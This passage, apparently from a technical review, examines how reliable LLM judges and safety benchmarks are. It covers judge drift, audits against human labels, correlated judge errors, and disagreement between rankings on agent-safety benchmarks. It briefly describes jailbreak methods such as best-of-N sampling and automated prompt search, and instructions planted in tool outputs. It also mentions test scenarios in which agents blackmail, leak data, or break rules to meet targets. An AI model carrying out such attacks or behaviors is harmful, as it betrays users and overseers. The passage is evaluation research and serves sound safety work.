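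The day's delay made little difference. In a follow-up, 80.5% of rankings matched between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. The problem occurred at more than one company, with typical same-day agreement ranging from 74% to 88% across four providers. On a server that the researchers controlled, with software designed to make results independent of batch size, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet but fell to 89.3% when eight other streams of requests ran at the same time.

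Averaging several runs into one ranking would make the result more repeatable. The researchers estimate by simulation that two such rankings would match exactly 98% of the time with five runs each, and 99.9% of the time with nine.

However, averaging removes only random differences, so it won't correct a judge that consistently misreads one kind of harm. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote several times on which of two answers was better. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, was right in 46.3% of cases with one vote and 48.2% with five. Its errors were almost the same each time, with a correlation above 0.94.

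### When the judge's version changes

Models go out of service, so anyone who runs a leaderboard will eventually have to replace the judge. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of upgrading a judge, moving to a larger model within the Qwen3 family and following four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. They used general tests of answer quality rather than safety tests.

The only clear improvement came from increasing Qwen3's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. This raised its accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, from 46.3% to 61.7%, and also helped on a set of human votes. Larger Qwen3 models brought smaller and less regular gains, and on PandaLM, a third test, the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the smallest one. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically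 significant. A different judge was most accurate on each of the three tests.

Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate without being interchangeable. If each is right in 85% of cases, they could still disagree on as many as 30% of them, and the ranking of target models may change if the new version's errors fall mostly on one model. Severity scores can also shift, as they did between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in Apollo Research's first example.

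A leaderboard's operators may not know that the judge has changed. Zhu and Zhang note that a model name without a date can come to refer to a newer model, and they recommend recording the exact version that the provider returns with every response. But an unchanged version label doesn't guarantee identical behavior. DeepSeek's service returned the same detailed label throughout their test, yet only about 88% of repeated rankings matched. To measure how a new judge version affects a leaderboard, its operators would have to keep the target models' old answers and have the old and new versions each score them several times.

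## Audits against human labels

Rewriting a judge's prompt or replacing its backbone shows that verdicts vary. To find out which verdicts are right, researchers compare them with labels that people gave to the same responses. HarmBench's own trained classifier agreed with people on 90% of responses in one audit but on only 45% in part of another. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the responses.

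### Four judges on responses that a fifth had flagged

The lowest figures come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), who collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tried five attack methods on four open-weight target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench. The simplest method sends the plain request many times. The others look for wording that gets an answer, through automated search (with or without feedback from a judge), by having a second model rewrite the request, or by sampling thousands of slightly altered copies (best-of-N).

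Schwinn and colleagues gave human labelers only the responses that StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned judge, had rated as harmful. The labelers scored each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

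This comparison used a subset of 2,746 responses. Half of the responses for each pairing of target model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the four judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Accuracy depended on the target model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. No attack was the hardest to judge on every target model, but outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.

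A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the automated search that used a judge's feedback to 0.64 for the search that didn't.

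The published breakdown of the labels lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 responses. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because Schwinn and colleagues also say that labels become rarer from 1 to 5. If so, StrongREJECT wrongly flagged 3.6 harmless responses for every harmful one it caught in this collection.

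False alarms on that scale can change which attack looks strongest. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for them by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In the example they highlight, this moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts and on nearly all requests after 10,000.

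Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged responses per request. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, five independent ones would include at least one harmful response about 70% of the time. The real probability is likely lower, since some requests probably produce false alarms repeatedly.

### Is "coin flip" a fair description?

Schwinn and colleagues write that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations. This is accurate for the subset they tested, but the filter makes that subset unusually hard.

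The StrongREJECT filter removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right, and kept the harmless responses that look harmful to a classifier. A judge identical to the filter would have flagged every response in the balanced subset and scored exactly 50%, because only half of them are harmful, even if it were right about 95% of all the outputs. None of the four audited judges is a copy of the filter, but they do a similar job, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

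A judge that is right on 55% of the hardest tenth of responses and 99% of the rest has an overall accuracy of about 95%. The audit can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it passed.

Precision falls with the base rate, which may well be very low for attacks that make thousands of attempts, so even the precision of 22% doesn't prove that StrongREJECT is a bad judge.

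An attack success rate, however, counts only flagged responses, so the hard subset is the part that matters. If most flagged responses are harmless, the reported rate is much too high, even if the judge handles refusals well. The coin-flip result is therefore a good reason to be cautious about jailbreak leaderboards, though it is a poor estimate of a judge's overall accuracy.

Errors in the human labels probably can't explain the result. Schwinn and colleagues hired outside workers to label the responses, then reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, about 19% of the "harmful" labels would be mistaken, because harmless responses are much more common. Even then, a perfect judge would score about 90% on the balanced subset.

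Other evidence suggests that hard cases alone don't reduce judges to chance-level accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of labeled responses. One set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with all refusals removed. Of these, 22% are successful jailbreaks, the same share as in the labels of Schwinn and colleagues. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, was right in 95.2% of cases. The prompted judge from *JailbreakBench* (2024), one of the weaker ones, was right in 85.5%. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, is about 94% for JADES and 82% for the JailbreakBench judge.

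Mu's second set has 400 responses and includes refusals. Each set comes from a team that also built one of the six judges, which could favor that judge, but JADES ranked first on both sets.

The next table compares the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier in four audits.

| Responses | Audit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 596 from HarmBench's validation set | Gao | 90% |
| 400, including refusals | Mu | 88% |
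| 100, half of them unsafe | Eiras and colleagues | 83% |
| The same 100, rewritten as stories | Eiras and colleagues | 75% |
| Flagged responses to plain requests, Gemma 27B | Schwinn and colleagues | 58% |
| Flagged responses to plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B | Schwinn and colleagues | 45% |

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to make evaluation easier by selecting the 41 requests on which judges did best. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% or 53% for all requests (they give both figures, in different places). Some of the gain is probably luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. A benchmark limited to these requests would also leave out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognize.

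### One set of responses, four harm rates

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three general models prompted to answer yes or no. All four judged the same 596 responses, and each reference label was the majority vote of three annotators. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and counts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Harm rate |
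|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 270 | 45% |

The same responses have a harm rate of 53% according to one judge and 3% according to another. The classifier missed 7 of the 270 harmful responses but raised 52 false alarms. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest precision, with 3 false alarms, but missed 223 harmful responses. Reporting precision alone would make it look like the best of the four judges.

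These results don't show that prompted judges are generally worse than trained classifiers. The largest of the three prompted models has only 7 billion parameters, and Gao ran them all in a compressed 4-bit form to fit them on one free graphics processor. Compression left 98.7% of the classifier's verdicts unchanged, but he didn't check how it affected the prompted models. He also didn't tune their prompt, and wording alone can change a judge's flagged rate severalfold. HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate their own classifier, so the classifier may have an advantage on it.

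The very low recalls could also come from a poor threshold. A model biased toward answering "no" can miss most harmful responses while still giving them higher scores than harmless ones. An AUROC for each prompted model would have distinguished a poor threshold from a real inability to tell harmful and harmless responses apart.

Mu's prompted judges, which all ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model, did much better. On the 400 responses that include refusals, StrongREJECT's written rubric was right 89.5% of the time and JADES 92.3%, compared with 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. Both methods break the judgment into parts, whereas the two prompted judges that Mu singles out as weaker rely mainly on a single verdict. A larger model and a more structured method can apparently make up the difference, though Mu's experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

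### Changing the style of a response

A judge that is accurate on one set of responses may do worse when the same content is written in a different style. Eiras and colleagues took 100 labeled responses, 50 of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting almost never changed whether a person considered a response harmful.

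The table shows how many of the 50 unsafe responses each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |

Turning the responses into stories raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36, the largest increase in the experiment. Even with only 50 unsafe responses, this increase is clearly larger than chance would explain, but WildGuard's increase of five misses is less certain. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer unsafe responses when they were written as stories, but its false alarms on the 50 safe responses rose from 6 to 9.

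WildGuard was the most accurate judge in every style, followed by Llama Guard, the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma. But Llama Guard overtook WildGuard on recall for stories, so which judge misses the least harm depends on how the target model writes.

Style could distort a target ranking much more than it distorted this judge ranking. Suppose two target models both give unsafe answers in 30% of cases, but one writes in the original style and the other in a storytelling style. At the error rates above, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 42% of the first model's answers and 29% of the second's, so the second model would look much safer because of its style.

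Real target models differ in many ways besides style. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 77% to 79% of those from four other models. GPT-4.1 mini raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard but agreed with people less often, notably on responses from DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B.

### Violence and financial advice

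Most requests in these audits are for things a model clearly shouldn't help with. Judges have more trouble with ordinary requests where a bad answer could still hurt someone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, compares six judges on both kinds of request. It has no human labels, so it measures agreement among the judges rather than their accuracy.

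GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. Three hundred of the requests ask for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for an automated decision such as estimating someone's credit score. Another 56 concern violence, crime, self-harm and other overt dangers. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave warnings.

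The next table shows agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it works with more than two raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
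| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed no more often than chance on whether a piece of advice was safe, even though pairs of judges gave the same answer in 74% of cases on average. This can happen when one judge disagrees with all the others. For example, if five judges call everything safe and a sixth calls everything unsafe, two-thirds of all pairs of verdicts match, but alpha is −0.2, below the chance level of 0.

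Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the financial advice unsafe, while the other judges labeled most of it safe. Haiku's stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. A leaderboard for financial assistants could therefore show very different rates of unsafe advice depending on which of these judges it used.

Haiku may be right, and a financial regulator might agree with it. The prompt called for a safety judgment without specifying whether a model may give such advice at all, so human labels wouldn't resolve the question until someone chose a policy for the labelers to follow.

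Some of the judges' inconsistencies are harder to defend as policy. GPT-4o mini sometimes estimated a credit score in a single sentence with no warning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled such a response safe in English but labeled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out.

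The comparison between the two categories is somewhat uneven because GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, and judges easily agree on such responses. Agreement about violence might be lower for a target model that complied more often.

### Judges that are wrong together

A majority vote among several judges can correct one judge's errors only if most of the others don't share them. When three judges are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, and with nine judges this rises to 98%. But if all nine make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

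Schwinn and colleagues found that their four judges made many of the same errors. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. The researchers also checked how often a judge was right when the other three were all wrong. Accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% in these cases for one judge, from 59% to 30% for another, and from 51% to 23% for a third. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would hardly have dropped. Voting can't correct these shared errors and may make them look more certain.

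The StrongREJECT filter probably exaggerates this pattern, since it selected harmless responses that had already fooled one judge. But researchers have found shared errors without such a filter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide the same information as n correlated ones:

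n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.39 between judges, a panel of nine is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right in more than 99.9%. The full panel did worse than its best member on two of three datasets and was at most 0.2 points better on the third.

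Newer and better judges share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset for safety training. The judges were right in 71% of cases on average, but their majority vote was right in only 68%. Their errors correlated at 0.60, so the three together are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

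Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent on RewardBench, a general test of preferences. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. This differs from Apollo Research's results on coding agents, where the strongest correlations were between models of the same family. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. On the safety pairs, a mixed panel of six frontier judges and five small ones had the best majority vote, at 71%, but this was no better than the average member of the three-judge panel.

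Correlated votes also make small differences between target models look more certain than they are. In one comparison, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons lost significance in this way.

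Some shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the judges appear to err together. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.59. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had similar values on RewardBench, at 92% and 0.56.

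Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random. The error correlation among ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels hardly matter, so the test doesn't rule out that bad labels inflate the correlation among frontier judges. On the safety pairs, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole correlation, which is a lot but perhaps possible if many of the pairs are close calls. To separate shared errors from bad labels, someone would have to relabel the cases where the judges unanimously contradict the label.

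### What the labelers counted as harmful

Two audits can disagree about a judge because their labelers answered different questions. Suppose a user asks for malicious software, and the target model willingly writes a program that doesn't run. Schwinn and colleagues would label this response as harmful, since their scale measures the model's intent and compliance and ignores technical errors. They would also count partial help with many caveats as harmful. Zhang's prompts for HarmBench required specific, actionable information, which a broken program may not provide. The JailMeter method in Mu's comparison checks both whether the response fulfills the harmful intent and whether it is complete enough.

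This could explain some disagreements between judges and people, but probably not StrongREJECT's low precision. Its developers designed it to discount answers that comply without giving useful information. A judge that strict should mostly flag responses that also count as harmful on a broader scale, but people judged 78% of the responses it flagged to be harmless.

Judges and human annotators agree more easily when they use the same definitions. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 responses using guidelines modeled on the prompt for the judge, GPT-4o. Kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.64. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o applied the definition roughly as people did, but it doesn't show that other people would choose the same definition.

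In one of the two datasets Mu used, annotators labeled each response as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as harmful. Counting them as failures would have changed the true harm rate and every judge's false positive rate, even if the judges' verdicts stayed the same.

### How often people agree with each other

Human labelers disagree even when they use the same definition. The three experts who labeled the 200 jailbreak responses in *JailbreakBench* agreed about 95% of the time. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors independently labeled 1,200 responses. Their kappa was only 0.65, even though they just had to decide whether the model had refused.

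Reviewers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but 0.54 on whether it legitimized the harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled it. One person then labeled the rest of the 859 responses. The high reliability on the verdict is some reassurance about those labels, but it is based on only 40 responses, and developers who calibrate a judge on the two components will be using noisier labels.

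Hard cases produce much more disagreement. The dataset in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately includes prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. When people relabeled some of them, 27.5% of the labels switched between safe and harmful, and kappa was 0.55. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested labels that a language model had assigned to responses near the boundary of a written policy. Individual annotators agreed with 72.6% of these labels, and the majority vote of ten annotators matched 82.7%.

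People who label agent trajectories also have to identify what went wrong. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students with experience in agent safety to classify 50 unsafe trajectories from *ATBench*. The students matched the final labels for the source of the risk in 82% to 86% of cases, but matched those for the type of failure in only 60% to 72%. They already knew that the trajectories were unsafe, so these results don't show how often they would have agreed with the labels on whether a trajectory was safe.

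Human disagreement limits what an audit can show about a good judge. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges and three people scored 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. On the final answers, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between two people. These correlations can't show whether the judges were right where the people disagreed, and they would be much the same if judges and people overlooked the same kind of harm.

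Text that misleads judge models can also mislead people. Gao had two annotators check 80 harmful responses to which he had added harmless text, such as an apology and refusal at the start. The annotators disagreed on five, all of which turned out to be harmful. In two of the five, the opening refusal had misled one annotator, as it had misled the judges.

Small differences between judges can therefore depend on the labels. On the 100 original responses that Eiras and colleagues used, WildGuard was right 93 times and Llama Guard 92 times. Changing one label could make them tie or put Llama Guard ahead. The responses came from a collection whose expert labelers had disagreed about 5% of the time.

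## Comparisons between benchmarks

An audit against human labels tests a judge on one collection of cases. People who choose a model or a judge from a leaderboard also need the ranking to hold on other collections. Researchers can check this by running the same models on several benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues did this with four agent-safety benchmarks and up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

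- R-Judge shows a model stored records of agents at work and asks whether each one is unsafe. The version they used has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of its tools. Fixed rules score the result.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. A language model helps grade how much of each task the agent completes.
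- AgentDojo also tests planted instructions, but scores the agent by checking the state of a simulated environment.

R-Judge tests a model as a judge, while the other three test it as an agent. A model could be good at spotting other agents' mistakes and still make the same mistakes itself.

### How far one model can move

Eighteen models have scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows six of them, with each model's rank among the 18 in brackets. Higher scores are better or safer.

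| Model | R-Judge, specificity | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18) | 0.52 (17) | 0.32 (17) | 0.89 (1) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1) | 0.76 (6=) | 0.87 (6=) | 0.77 (4) |
| Nova Lite | 0.94 (2) | 0.79 (2) | 0.88 (5) | 0.76 (5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.86 (4) | 0.85 (1) | 0.76 (12) | 0.61 (8) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6) | 0.59 (15) | 0.94 (1) | 0.42 (13) |
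| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14) | 0.71 (9=) | 0.81 (9) | 0.24 (17=) |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last or next to last on everything else. As a judge, it flagged 96% of the harmless records. Its AgentHarm score may not reflect caution, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and small models fail at many tasks.

Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain because it covers only the 116 of 300 outputs that were valid. The score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74, depending on whether the invalid outputs count as successful attacks or as safe.

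The three benchmarks partly agree, since o3-mini and Nova Lite do fairly well on all of them. But GPT-4.1 nano ranks first on one and thirteenth on another, so a developer who used a different benchmark's score could easily choose a different model.

The choice of metric also matters within R-Judge, whose official metric is F1. A judge that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge output. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all of them can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records and roughly 55% of the unsafe ones, but its F1 of 0.702 was barely higher than the score for always answering "unsafe".

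When Wang and colleagues resampled the cases in each of the three benchmarks, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, so having too few test cases can't explain why the rankings change between benchmarks. They ran each model only once, so the resampling doesn't capture variation between runs.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across 18 models. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and those that were good at recognizing harmless records seemed more willing to do harmful tasks. That earlier result could be explained as a trade-off in which wary models refuse more but also raise more false alarms, but the 18-model result doesn't support this.

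The early result could easily have arisen by chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated rankings of seven models would reach that level about as often, while unrelated rankings of 18 models would reach it only about 3% of the time.

Even 18 models is a small sample, especially when several come from the same developer. The estimate was +0.02 with all 18 models, but ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also changed with the set of models, from 0.85 among the first nine to 0.16 among 20.

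Any correlation between two short leaderboards is uncertain, including some in earlier sections. For example, MobileRisk has only six backbones, so the taus between different metrics are compatible with a wide range of true values.

The other two pairs of benchmarks were also weakly correlated, at +0.30 for R-Judge with InjecAgent and −0.33 for InjecAgent with AgentHarm. AgentDojo and InjecAgent should agree most, since both test planted instructions, but only five models have AgentDojo scores, too few to tell whether they do.

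### Checks against other behavior

To test whether the benchmark scores predict behavior outside the benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared them with three other measurements: success in 40 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safety on 50 harmful requests under three published jailbreak templates.

More knowledgeable models might do better on every benchmark, which would create correlations that have nothing to do with safety. The researchers combined MMLU with GPQA, a harder science test, into a single capability score. They removed the part of each ranking that this score predicted, then correlated what was left. The table shows the results with 95% intervals, computed by resampling developers, with each developer's models kept together.

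| Benchmark score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

None of the three safety scores has a detectable correlation with task success after controlling for capability. This is only weak evidence that no correlation exists, because the sample has just 18 models. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4.

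The correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail depends on the R-Judge metric. Among the 18 models with all the scores, it is +0.41 for specificity and −0.46 for recall, and neither is statistically significant. Reporting only one of these could therefore suggest a relationship in either direction.

AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety is the only clear result in the table. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and the correlation is evidence that they do measure this. It is much weaker evidence about planted instructions, leaks or honest mistakes. The result also depends somewhat on two models that had no usable AgentHarm scores. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

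The jailbreak test had to be made harder before it could rank models well. With a single template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the test's correlation with AgentHarm was only 0.50.

### Twelve newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on 12 models, including several from 2026, using AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table gives unsafe rates for five of the models, so lower is better.

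| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark materially changes which models look safest.

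Some of this disagreement comes from benchmarks that barely separate the models. Ten of the 12 models have an unsafe rate of zero on InjecAgent. On AgentHarm, ten of 11 models have rates between 0.04 and 0.20, and with only 50 tasks per model, the intervals around many of those rates overlap. But noise can't explain why Grok 4.20 is by far the worst model on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo.

The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying, because both test whether models resist planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in InjecAgent and apparently none in AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as a real weakness of capable models that follow all instructions, including planted ones. They point out that the models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces (tau between 0.76 and 0.92).

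That consistency rules out a quirk of one workplace, but not a scoring fault that affected all of them, such as a reversed scale. Such a fault would matter a lot for the overall conclusion, because the average rank correlation among the three benchmarks other than InjecAgent is about −0.2, and reversing AgentDojo would change it to about +0.4. There is no direct evidence of a fault, but reading a few dozen of the recorded attacks would probably show whether there is one.

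### The same judges on different trajectories

Judge rankings look more stable than target rankings, at least at first. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a family of trained judges and compares them with 17 others on three sets of agent records:

- R-Judge, whose records average about five turns.
- ASSE-Safety, the 1,476 safety records in ASSEBench. ASSEBench also has 817 security records, and it provides strict and lenient standards for judging.
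- An early version of ATBench, with 500 generated trajectories that average nine turns.

The next table shows Spearman's rho between the published rankings of the 20 judges. The last column includes only the nine judges with an F1 above 80% on R-Judge.

| Benchmarks compared | All 20, by F1 | All 20, by accuracy | Best nine, by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and ASSE-Safety | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.40 |
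| R-Judge and ATBench | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| ASSE-Safety and ATBench | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The correlations across all 20 judges are high mainly because some judges can hardly do the task. F1 on R-Judge ranges from 2% for ShieldGemma to 95% for Gemini 3 Flash, and any reasonable benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Among the nine best judges, the ranking on R-Judge is almost unrelated to the rankings on the other two benchmarks.

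Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrower, and nine judges is a small sample, so the correlation of −0.40 isn't good evidence of a real reversal. But people who choose a judge from a leaderboard generally choose from the top, where these rankings are least reliable.

Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on R-Judge by F1, but eighth on ASSE-Safety and ninth on ATBench. Its precision is about 90% or higher on all three, but its recall falls from 92% on R-Judge to 63% on ASSE-Safety and 52% on ATBench.

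Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly every record as unsafe, yet ranks ninth or tenth out of 20 by F1 on all three benchmarks. By accuracy it ranks 16th, 14th and last. Its F1 rank is stable because F1 overrates a model that flags nearly everything, and all three benchmarks share this flaw.

How developers build a benchmark can also favor particular judges. Four models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ, helped label the early ATBench, and people reviewed every case on which the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 ranks second on that benchmark, compared with fifth and sixth elsewhere. But QwQ caught only 28% of the unsafe trajectories when tested as a judge, so helping with the labels didn't guarantee a good score. The AgentDoG judges, which were trained on trajectories from the same generation process (though with different tools), took three of the top four places on ATBench.

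### One name, several versions

The later version of ATBench has 1,000 trajectories and is much harder. *ATBench* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 90% on the early version to 69% on the later one, and the best AgentDoG judge's accuracy drops from 93% to 64%. A judge that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.664 on the later version, higher than 10 of the 17 judges tested. The top-ranked judge also depends on the metric, since GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 and Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy.

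Twelve judges have published results on both versions of ATBench. The rank correlation between the two versions by F1 is 0.83, so they agree with each other about as well as the new version agrees with R-Judge, a different benchmark (0.87).

R-Judge also varies in size between versions. Its original paper describes 569 records, the current release has 571, and *RePolicy* (2026) reports results on an R-Judge with 1,242. R-Judge scores from two publications are hard to compare unless both give the number of records.

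Rankings may change less when developers adapt a benchmark to a new harness. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) applies ATBench's method to two agent systems. Most judges scored lower on the Codex version, especially specialized guard models, but their overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

### Failures without an attacker

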